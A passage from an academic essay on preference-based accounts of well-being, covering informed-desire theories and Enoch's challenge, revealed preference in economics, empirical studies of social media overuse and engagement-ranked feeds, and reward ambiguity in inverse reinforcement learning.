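Railton's example is persuasive partly because Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus both want Lonnie to feel better and differ only in how much they know about achieving it. Heathwood could give the same verdict on the milk without an adviser. The adviser makes a difference only where information would change what someone wants for its own sake. For example, a man who lives for his career might care less about promotion once he learned, vividly and in full, what his children's childhood is like and what missing it would be like.

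### Can one person hold all the information?

Several critics have doubted that the idea of a fully informed person is coherent. David Velleman's objection, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), concerns how the facts are presented to her.

1. What a person wants, once she has considered a fact, depends on how she represents it to herself as well as on the fact.
2. There is more than one accurate and vivid way to represent the same fact.
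3. So there may be no single answer to the question what she would want if she vividly represented all the facts.

A student thinking of becoming a surgeon could learn about the work from a table of hours and survival rates, a film of one night on call, or a novel. All three could be accurate and still leave her with different desires. Giving her all three doesn't settle the matter, because her desires could also depend on the order she takes them in and how long she dwells on each. If a theorist picks the presentation that leads to the right desire, he is no longer using the presentation to determine which desire is right.

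Sobel had himself attacked the idea of a fully informed adviser in 1994, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. He argued that descriptions can't tell the adviser what each possible life would be like, so she has to experience the lives herself, but some experiences are possible only for someone who has not had others. After kissing many people, she can't experience a first kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. Nor can she experience an Amish life as someone who has never known anything else if she has already spent a lifetime in Manhattan.

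Sobel also considers a version in which the adviser forgets each life before she starts the next, and regains all her memories at the end. She must still rank the lives from a single point of view, and remembering what it was like to be sheltered and content is different from being sheltered and content. Whatever point of view she ends up with will favour some of the lives over others.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), connects this difficulty with the adviser's authority. To appreciate from the inside a life of prayer, or a life of racing cars, a person needs the sensibilities that go with it, and no ordinary personality has them all. If the adviser keeps the personality of the woman she advises, there are lives she can't appreciate, so she isn't fully informed. If she acquires whatever traits each life requires, she becomes a very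 different sort of person, and the woman may reasonably wonder why that person's wishes should determine what is good for *her*. Oliver had much the same doubt about having Oscar perfect his taste, but on this theory he can't reply that the expert may be a good judge of art and a bad model for him, because what is good for him is by definition what the adviser wishes.

Giving each outlook a vote would not help either. Suppose a woman could become a nun, a sailor or a doctor, and each life would change her outlook. As a nun, she would rank the lives nun, sailor, doctor. As a sailor, she would rank them sailor, doctor, nun, and as a doctor, doctor, nun, sailor. Two of the three outlooks put the nun above the sailor, two put the sailor above the doctor, and two put the doctor above the nun. A majority vote therefore cannot determine which life is best for her.

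Sobel counts Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) among the articles that deny that anyone could have an accurate forecast of all her options. The order in which she got the information might also matter. A childhood among books followed by a year at sea could leave her with different preferences than the same experiences in reverse, and ten lives can be experienced in 3,628,800 different orders.

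These objections are weaker against small comparisons than against large ones. One person can taste vanilla and pistachio with a clean palate and an equal appetite, and she can probably learn enough about two towns to know which she would rather live in. A preference theorist could also accept that when different accurate presentations of the options lead a person to different desires, neither option is better for her. But then the theory would often give no guidance on whether to have children or enter a convent, the decisions for which people would most like an informed adviser.

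### Enoch's challenge

The objection that has received most attention in recent years would apply even if a fully informed person were possible. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) directs it at every theory on which any kind of value consists in how we would respond under ideal conditions. Defenders of such a theory have to explain why they use those conditions rather than our actual ones. The natural explanation is that better-informed people respond more reliably, as a watch is more reliable when its batteries are charged. But this assumes that value is independent of their responses, as the time is independent of the watch, so a defender of the constitutive reading can't use it.

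Enoch then considers what else the theorist could say. As Sobel sets them out, there are three further answers.

The theorist might say that informed desires give better results. They do rule out the bad marriage and include the pineapple. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that they get every case right, but replies that many different theories could be built to do the same. Without some further reason in the theory's favour, the appeal to ideal conditions is only an ad hoc fix for the cases that went wrong.

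Lewis gives a second answer. When people aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more afterwards. Enoch agrees that people do this, but he thinks the best explanation is that they believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of them, and take full imagination to be a good way of finding out about these values. If so, people who do this are assuming the view of value that Lewis wanted to do without.

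The third answer is the revisionary one, which Enoch exempts from his argument. Several of the philosophers he targets intended their accounts this way. Lewis said that he did, and Sobel lists Brandt, Williams and Railton with him. Enoch's conclusion is therefore narrower than his title suggests.

Enoch has one more argument, and he says that much depends on it. People adopt these theories because they think that a person's good must suit her, or that her reasons must be able to move her. Enoch points out that both thoughts are about actual people. Railton wanted what is good for Lonnie to engage Lonnie, but Lonnie-Plus is somebody else. The natural theory for Railton is therefore one about actual desires, and he would have held it if it hadn't given such bad results. Enoch concludes that the move to informed desires goes against the reason for being a subjectivist, and that the only reason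 to make it is to avoid the counterexamples to the actual-desire theory.

### Replies from Sobel, Kauppinen and Dorsey

Sobel answers the first part with the ice cream test and the idea that a desire based on a false picture of its object isn't really for that object. In reply to the argument about actual desires, he denies that people are alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to an unfamiliar town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd for a visitor to refuse because any desire she formed from the answer would be foreign to her. Parents say "try it, you might like it", and a child who does like it learns something about herself. People are also often alienated from desires they actually have, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want a cigarette, so counting all of a person's actual desires is a poor way to ensure that her good isn't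 alien to her.

This second reply seems to succeed, and Enoch had conceded that if his argument about actual desires failed, subjectivists would have all the reason they needed to idealise. The ice cream reply succeeds only partly, because it gives a good reason to discount a desire that depends on a mistake about its object, but a weaker reason to count a desire that a person doesn't have. A man with no interest in opera has no mistaken desire to correct. If ten years of exposure would make him love it, the exposure may have shown him what opera is like or it may have changed his tastes, and Sobel's account needs to distinguish the two.

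Sobel's ice cream taster also wants to enjoy her ice cream all along, and she only learns from the test which flavour she will enjoy. Donald Hubin develops this idea into a theory on which only actual desires for ends count, and a person's disappointment on getting what she thought she wanted is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel replies that Enoch can't give this answer, because Enoch says that anyone who favours desires for ends over other actual desires owes the same kind of explanation as the idealisers. That is a good reply to Enoch, but it doesn't count against Hubin and Heathwood. If their theory handles the cases equally well, there is less need for an adviser.

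Sobel's own earlier work raises the most awkward problem for his defence of idealising. He says that idealising is justified because it promises an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, and that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't deliver one. But in 1994 he had argued that nobody could have such a forecast for whole lives. He acknowledges the difficulty and still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available, claiming only to have removed one of the objections to them. Enoch rejected the defence in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

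Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, calls Sobel's answer only partial and offers one, drawn from Hume and Adam Smith, that covers morality and art as well as welfare. If everyone acted on immediate, uncorrected responses, we would face practical problems such as constant quarrels, since each of us favours our own friends. To solve these problems, we learn to discount the responses people have in some circumstances and rely on those they have in others, which means treating certain points of view as authoritative. Different problems call for different points of view, so the authoritative one is an impartial spectator's for moral approval and that of something like Hume's critic for aesthetic approval. This explanation does not require assuming that values already existed for the spectator to detect.

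This is an attractive account of why people came to respect informed and impartial judges. It also explains why a fashionable singer can be admirable for her clothes but not for how she treats her assistants. But a constitutive theorist has to say what makes something count as a problem or a solution. If a problem is whatever frustrates people's actual desires, then what is desirable still ultimately depends on those desires. On that view, the women outside Mahabubnagar, who apparently didn't object to their situation, had less of a problem than their neighbours who did.

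Dorsey thinks that both sides have failed to distinguish two uses of idealisation. It can be used to find out what a person *would* value if she were better informed, which is then treated as her good, or to find out what she already values. People are often confused about what they value, or have conflicting attitudes, so looking at a person's attitudes once they are consistent may be the best way to discover what she really cares about. Dorsey argues that subjectivism does require this second kind of idealisation. It avoids Enoch's challenge because the independent fact that the procedure has to get right, as there is with the watch, is a fact about what the woman values. Using the procedure therefore doesn't commit anyone to values that exist apart from her.

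This reply is probably the best of the three answers to Enoch, but it succeeds by defending a weaker claim. A woman raised in a repressive community may have consistent attitudes that were all formed by what the community told her, so making them more consistent would not free her from its influence. Dorsey's view of valuing also brings back Socrates' argument. In *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), he holds that to value something is to believe that it is good for you. If the woman believes that singing is good for her, she presumably has some reason, and that reason can hardly be that she believes it. Cohen's principle applies here because the attitude that decides the matter is now a judgement rather than a mere liking. Dorsey could answer that he is explaining what makes things good for people, not defining the word "good", so her belief needn't be about itself. This removes the circle from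 the definition, but if she accepted his theory and wondered whether singing was good for her, she would still have nothing to examine except her own opinion.

### Which theories make preference the source of value

Heathwood holds the plainest constitutive theory, on which a thing is good for a person because she wants it. Brandt's and Harsanyi's standards are also constitutive, but they use informed preferences instead of actual ones. Lewis's account of value is constitutive too, though only for people enough like us. Sobel insists that a mere correlation between informed preferences and value isn't enough to make a theory subjectivist. A philosopher who thought that informed people infallibly notice independent values would not be a subjectivist, though he might agree with one about every case.

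Railton's adviser is harder to classify. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids as a good doctor would. Fluids would help Lonnie because he is dehydrated, and they would help even if nobody had imagined an adviser. So the adviser's wishes are evidence of what will make Lonnie feel better. They could be the source of value only for what Lonnie ultimately cares about. Sidgwick's final view, with its dictate of reason, and Nussbaum's list both allow that a fully informed person could still want the wrong things, so on these views informed preference is at most evidence of value.

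If actual preferences are the source of value, nobody's good is alien to her. But a theorist who holds this view can't say that anyone wants the wrong thing for its own sake, or that people who have learned to do without have lost much. A theorist who appeals to informed preferences can say more about error, but has to describe an adviser who may be impossible, and has to allow that a person may not care now about what is good for her. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood argues that every theory of well-being has to allow this, and that sophisticated objectivists can accept it as well. If he is right, the recluse is not a special problem for objective-list theorists. They can tell her that she would care about friendship if she understood it properly, and Railton would have to tell Lonnie nearly the same thing about a drink he doesn't want.

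## Choices as a measure of welfare in economics and on social media

Economists usually estimate how much better or worse off a new tax or bus route would make people from records of what people bought at different prices. They can't consult a fully informed version of everyone affected. Social media companies have far more detailed records, and their software ranks posts largely by predicting what each user will click on or keep watching. If a person's choices show what is good for her, both groups already have most of the evidence they need to measure her welfare.

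### What consistent purchases show

Paul Samuelson supplied the theory behind this practice in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Economists at the time explained purchases by supposing that consumers maximise utility, which nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of demand from purchases alone. His central assumption, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that consumers choose consistently. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

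In symbols, let *p·x* be the cost of bundle *x* at prices *p*. Suppose she buys *x* at prices *p* and a different bundle *y* at prices *q*. The condition is:

if *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then *q·x* > *q·y*

For example, a woman spends her spare money on concert tickets and wine. Bundle A is four tickets and two bottles, and bundle B is two tickets and four bottles. In March a ticket costs £10 and a bottle £5, and she buys A for £50. She could have had B for £40, so she has revealed a preference for A over B. In April tickets go up to £20 and she buys B for £60. This is consistent with her earlier choice, because A would now cost £90. If instead tickets had fallen to £5 and wine had gone up to £10, and she had bought B for £50, she would have violated the condition, because she could have had A for £40.

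A violation doesn't prove that she is irrational, since she may have grown fonder of wine in the meantime. A diner who always ordered whatever on the menu was worst for him would be consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that someone is choosing well. Samuelson ended his 1938 paper by saying that nothing in it touched the problem of welfare economics. He adopted the phrase "revealed preference" ten years later.

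Economists who draw conclusions about welfare therefore have to assume both that the woman bought A because she preferred it and that what she prefers is better for her. They can then measure her benefit in money. If she would have paid up to £70 for A but paid £50, she gained £20, which economists call her consumer surplus.

### Manners, loyalty and false beliefs

Amartya Sen attacked the first assumption in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Suppose the police hold two prisoners, each of whom cares only about his own sentence. Each shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both follow a code of loyalty and stay silent, they act as if each cared about the other's sentence, and both get shorter sentences than if both had confessed. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that each does care about the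 other's sentence.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy if she helps because another person's suffering upsets her and she would feel better if it stopped. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks she ought to, even though she expects that another choice would leave her better off. Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple only out of good manners, he does have reason to complain, because he would have enjoyed the large apple more than the one he would have chosen.

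*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a case in which economists can't get around this by offering people the right choices. Norma has some money to divide and splits it equally, because she would feel responsible for an unequal split. She would most like somebody else to decide to give her everything. Suppose we offer to hand the decision to a third party who will reliably do that. If she accepts, she is still responsible for the outcome, so she declines and splits the money equally. A planner guided by her choices would wrongly conclude that equal sharing is best for her. The paper proposes to supplement choices with people's reports of their own well-being.

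People's choices also depend on their beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, and an observer who didn't know this might conclude that he would rather die than live with her. The shopper who picked up the wrong tin of coffee is a more ordinary example. Daniel Hausman has argued that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. An economist can often guess a supermarket shopper's beliefs well enough, but her guess is an additional premise that she can't get from the record of purchases.

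Sen concluded that economists had exaggerated how hard it is to find out what people want by asking them, and had underestimated how hard it is to infer it from what they do.

### When preferences are good evidence of welfare

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and Michael McPherson attack the second assumption. They deny that satisfying a preference is what makes a life go better, but they think economists can still use preferences as evidence of what does. What someone prefers is a good sign of what benefits her if she is self-interested, well informed and a good judge of what is good for her.

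Each of these conditions rules out a kind of case. Norma's equal split isn't self-interested, and the coffee shopper is misinformed. The malnourished women outside Mahabubnagar knew what hunger was like, but their apparent contentment was poor evidence that they were doing well. But someone who chooses between two kinds of bread she has eaten for years probably meets all three. If she pays to protect a rainforest she will never see, she may be informed and have excellent judgement, but her payment doesn't measure a benefit to her.

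This applies the evidential reading to economics. Finding good judges without already knowing what is good seems easier here than it was for the choir poll. Nobody needs a theory of welfare to know that malnutrition is bad for people, and an economist can use such knowledge to decide whether to trust a set of preferences. But when people disagree about what makes a life go well, she will have to rely on her own views or decline to give a verdict.

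Hausman and McPherson's argument also leaves open how much weight a government should give to people's choices apart from what those choices show about their welfare. A person may be entitled to spend her evenings badly, which would be a reason to leave her alone but wouldn't show that her evenings are good for her.

### Contradictory choices

Many people's choices are inconsistent in ways that changes in taste don't easily explain. Suppose that on Sunday a woman chooses to spend Monday evening reading a novel instead of looking at her phone. When Monday evening comes, she picks up the phone. She could also do the ironing, but she never chooses to when the novel or the phone is available.

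*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, proposes a way to measure welfare in such cases. It distinguishes the options from "ancillary conditions", such as when the person chooses or which option comes first on a list. These conditions can affect her choice, but they don't change the options themselves. One option counts as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. On this measure, the novel and the phone are both better for the woman than ironing, but neither is better than the other.

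This approach doesn't require an economist to decide which choice expresses the woman's true preference. But the less consistent people's choices are, the less we can learn from the measure about their welfare, and we are most likely to want guidance when their choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to discard some choices, for instance when there is evidence that a person misperceived her options. If the economist discarded what the woman chose on Monday night, the novel would count as better for her than the phone.

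Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a more ambitious version of this idea in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. These economists try to remove the effects of the faults to recover the inner agent's preferences, and they treat those preferences as the person's own. Infante and his colleagues see no good reason to believe in this inner agent.

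In a well-known example, a diner in a cafeteria takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit if the fruit is. Purification assumes that one of these choices is a mistake. But the diner may have no false beliefs about cake or fruit, and may have reasoned well each time. Even with unlimited attention, memory and intelligence, he might still be drawn to whichever he saw first, because being drawn to something isn't an error in reasoning. So improving his reasoning need not produce a single preference between cake and fruit.

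The criticism seems right about the cafeteria but wrong about the coffee shopper, who will agree that she made a mistake as soon as she reads the label. We can see this without imagining a flawless agent inside her. The woman with the novel is a harder case. She knows on both days what the phone and the novel are like, so correcting her information won't settle which choice to count. Someone who counts only Sunday's choice favors what she wants when she is planning over what she wants when she is tired, and needs a reason for doing so.

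Sugden would rather evaluate policies by the opportunities they give people than by how well they satisfy reconstructed preferences. His approach avoids choosing between Sunday and Monday, but it no longer uses choices to find out how well the woman's life is going.

### Choosing the option that seems less happy

Some economists measure welfare with surveys of happiness or life satisfaction instead of choices. They sometimes assume that the two would agree if people knew what would make them happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested part of this assumption. They described pairs of options to people and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Both answers came from the same person's expectations, so a wrong forecast of happiness could not explain a disagreement between them.

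The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. Most answered both questions, and some answered only one. In one scenario, respondents compared an $80,000 job that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a $140,000 job that allowed about 6.

On average, the choice and the prediction agreed 83 percent of the time. But most of the disagreements went in one direction, as shown by these results from people who answered both questions.

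| Choice between A and B | Respondents | Expected to be happier with A but would choose B | Expected to be happier with B but would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep (A) or more income (B) | Denver | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep (A) or more income (B) | National sample | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep (A) or more income (B) | Cornell | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest (A) or a practical career (B) | Cornell | 35% | 3% |
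| An apple (A) or an orange (B) | Cornell | 3% | 2% |

The Cornell figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness. The fruit scenario was a check on the method, because the researchers expected people to choose the fruit they would enjoy more, and nearly everyone did. In all seven scenarios that offered more money in return for something else, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

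Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of what people would choose. The next best predictors were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. These other predictors are a problem for Mill's claim that people desire nothing but happiness, although he could reply that a sense of purpose may be part of what a person counts as her happiness.

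Benjamin and colleagues collected only hypothetical choices, and people offered a real job might choose differently. Even if they chose the same way, it would be hard to interpret the answers of the 35 percent of students who said they would take the practical career. Some may have been thinking of their parents, and others may have reasonably cared about something besides happiness. Still others may have given too much weight to salary, as some psychologists think people tend to do when trying to choose sensibly. Hausman and McPherson would treat the choice as good evidence of the student's welfare only in some of these cases, and we can't tell from the survey which students fall into them.

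### Paying to use an app less

Some people will pay to restrict their own later choices, which suggests that they don't expect to endorse those choices. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments.

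The bonus treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

The limit treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept using them until the last weeks of the experiment. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A consumer with no self-control problem would have little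 reason to pay for it, because she could simply use her phone less.

Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more of something today than one would have chosen in advance. They put their measurements into a mathematical model in which overuse today strengthens the habit and so increases use tomorrow. According to the model, people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day less on average, or 31 percent. But people differ widely. According to a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

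The 31 percent figure depends on some of the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. But when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population more closely, their estimate went up.

The researchers identify overuse by comparing two of a person's own choices, the limit she sets today and the time she would spend tomorrow. If no choices are discarded, neither is better for her on Bernheim and Rangel's measure. People kept their limits for weeks, paid for them, and reported that their actual use had come closer to their ideal, which is a fairly good reason to think that the limit expresses a settled preference. But some of the extra minutes may have been worth having, since a woman who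 sets a limit at breakfast doesn't know that an old friend will write to her that evening.

Cutting back on the apps also helped people less than one might expect if a third of their use was a mistake. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people found it easier to concentrate. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The limit raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The interventions were short, so slower effects may not have shown up. In a 2025 study, five additional weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

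Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives American users a consumer surplus of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. So it seems right that someone can use an app too much by her own standards and still be better off with it than without it. But the surplus estimates also infer benefits from choices, and they generally assume that everyone else is using the platform.

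### Using an app one would rather did not exist

That assumption matters because a student may join TikTok only because her friends are on it. She might then prefer that TikTok didn't exist, even though deleting her own account would make her worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* and test for it with American college students.

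*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues 2026), a policy brief, describes the experiment more simply. More than 1,000 students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told them that they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. This gives students a reason to be honest, since someone who exaggerates her price may miss an offer she would have liked.

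The researchers varied what would happen to everyone else:

- If other students carried on as usual, the average user wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. About 90 percent of users put a positive value on access.
- If the researchers also asked the other participants at the university to deactivate, and some of them presumably would, the averages fell to $39 and $37.
- If every participant at the university deactivated, including the user herself, the average user would *pay* $24 to bring this about for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

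Non-users were even keener to have the platforms switched off, with 83 percent willing to pay something for a campus without TikTok and 56 percent for one without Instagram. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok.

Some accounts of the research give slightly different amounts, such as $59 and $28 for TikTok in UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026).

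A student can use TikTok and still wish it didn't exist without being weak-willed or confused. Suppose her valuations match the TikTok averages. She likes a campus without TikTok best, being on TikTok with everyone else second, and being the only one off it least. The gap between the first two is worth $24 to her, and the gap between the last two is worth $55. When she opens the app, she correctly picks the better of the two options she has. This doesn't show that she is glad TikTok exists, because a campus without it was never one of her options. Even her willingness to pay $55 for access partly reflects how unpleasant it would be to be left out.

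The same point applies to research on competition. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that the value people place on other social apps rises more when everyone loses TikTok than when they give it up alone. So an economist who studies only individual choices can be wrong about which apps people would use instead.

These results show what students prefer when they consider a wider set of options, but they don't show that a campus ought to get rid of TikTok. The average of minus $24 includes many people who would have to be paid to accept the deactivation, since only 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. Willingness to pay also depends partly on how much money a student has.

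The students' answers to different questions also fit together imperfectly. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. Yet more TikTok users than Instagram users would pay to have their platform switched off on campus for four weeks. Individual students' answers to the two questions were highly correlated, and a month without TikTok on one campus differs from a world without it. Even so, it would be unwise to treat either number as the share of users who wish the platform didn't exist. For comparison, only 5 percent of respondents would prefer a world without Maps, which people don't use to keep up with their friends.

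The participants were college students, who are unusually active on social media and may be unusually worried about missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues expect such traps to affect other groups too, though probably to different degrees.

### What time on a feed can reveal

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company that wanted only to make its users happy could still do badly if it judged its success by how long they stayed. They compare it to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

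Their model divides a user into a long-run self and an impulsive self, and works as follows.

1. The user sees one item after another. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her long-run self on average, and costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead.
2. After each item, her interest continues with probability *q*. On average, she therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items.
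3. With probability *p*, an item also appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without thinking, even if her long-run self has had enough. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average, and each of them costs her *W*.
4. Before she opens the app, her long-run self estimates what the whole visit will be worth, and stays away if the answer is negative.

If she does open the app, the average length of her visit and its average net benefit are:

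length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Let each item be worth 2 and cost 1. The table shows what happens as the company changes the feed.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Average number of items | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
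| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last two rows, the average visit is equally long, but one feed is worth 20 to the user and the other is worth no more to her than staying away. A company that sees only the average length can't tell the two feeds apart. If it lengthens visits by making the feed harder to stop, the average will keep rising until *p* passes 10/11, at which point she stops coming at all.

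Kleinberg and colleagues allow that tempting content isn't always bad. If more tempting items are also more valuable, longer visits can go with happier users up to a point and less happy users beyond it. A company therefore needs evidence besides time spent, such as users' own reports.

The model assumes that the user foresees how long she will stay, so on average the feed can never leave her worse off than staying away would. But in the digital addiction experiment, the control group underestimated their future use by about 4 percent. People who make this mistake could end up worse off than the table shows for the last tolerable feed.

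A bigger assumption is that only the long-run self's benefits count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt this as a point of view and call the long-run preferences the person's "actual" ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would ask for a justification. The assumption is reasonable for someone who feels regret every time she puts her phone down, but nothing in the model justifies it. If someone's long-run self wanted her to work every evening until midnight, the model would count an hour of enjoyable videos as a loss.

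### Asking people about their own feeds

In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, which included replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

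Compared with the most recent tweets, the algorithm's selection contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). It also left people feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but they liked its *political* tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets, so time spent and stated preferences gave different results for politics.

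These differences are modest and were measured at a single point in time, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. Milli and colleagues also note that a separate study of Facebook and Instagram found no effect of ranking algorithms on users' political hostility over periods of up to three months. Still, the result for political tweets is hard to explain if engagement simply measures what people want to see.

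Suppose an algorithm shows a man angry political tweets because he clicks on them, but he says in a survey that he would rather not see them. His clicks and his answer reveal either two preferences or an impulse and a preference. His answer may be more considered, and it may also be the one that makes him look better. To conclude that the survey shows what is good for him, we would need a further argument that what he says he wants is worth wanting.

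The researchers then took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and made a new feed from the ten that the person said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's feed did, and about as much towards the other side. People apparently objected only to hostility aimed at their own side.

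There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, because there were only twenty tweets to choose from and Twitter had selected half of them for engagement. The researchers also tried a version that put the less hostile tweet first when a person had rated two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the preference for the less hostile tweet came from the researchers, since the users had rated the two equally.

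## Inferring a person's values from behaviour

Unlike buying bread, choosing a turn at a junction matters mainly because of where it leads many turns later. Computer scientists use a method called inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people want from long sequences of such choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The function is easy to write for chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but it is much less clear what to write for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning starts instead from the actions of someone who can already scramble eggs, and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible.

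Economists developed nearly the same method separately, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain in a survey of both fields. The observer describes a person's situation by the states she can be in, the actions open to her, the probability *p* that an action leads to each next state, the reward *r* for each action, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that shrinks later rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of carrying on as well as possible:

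*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in each one. The observer sees the states and actions and has to find *r*.

Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off. Rawat and Rust also report that Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

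A route planner can succeed if its reward function produces good imitations of drivers' behaviour, even if it doesn't capture what they really want. Finding out a person's true preferences is much harder. Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish these two aims in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, and there are always many. One of them gives every outcome the same reward, which makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward also leaves the same behaviour optimal.

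A less obvious change is to give a commuter a bonus when she reaches the bridge and take the same amount away when she leaves it. If Φ(*s*) is the bonus attached to state *s*, the new reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is:

*r′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The bonuses cancel along any route, so an observer can't tell from her commuting whether she likes arriving at the bridge and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about either. This ambiguity does little harm while the roads stay the same, because the two reward functions rank all her plans in the same order. The constant reward does more harm, because a helper who believed in it would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

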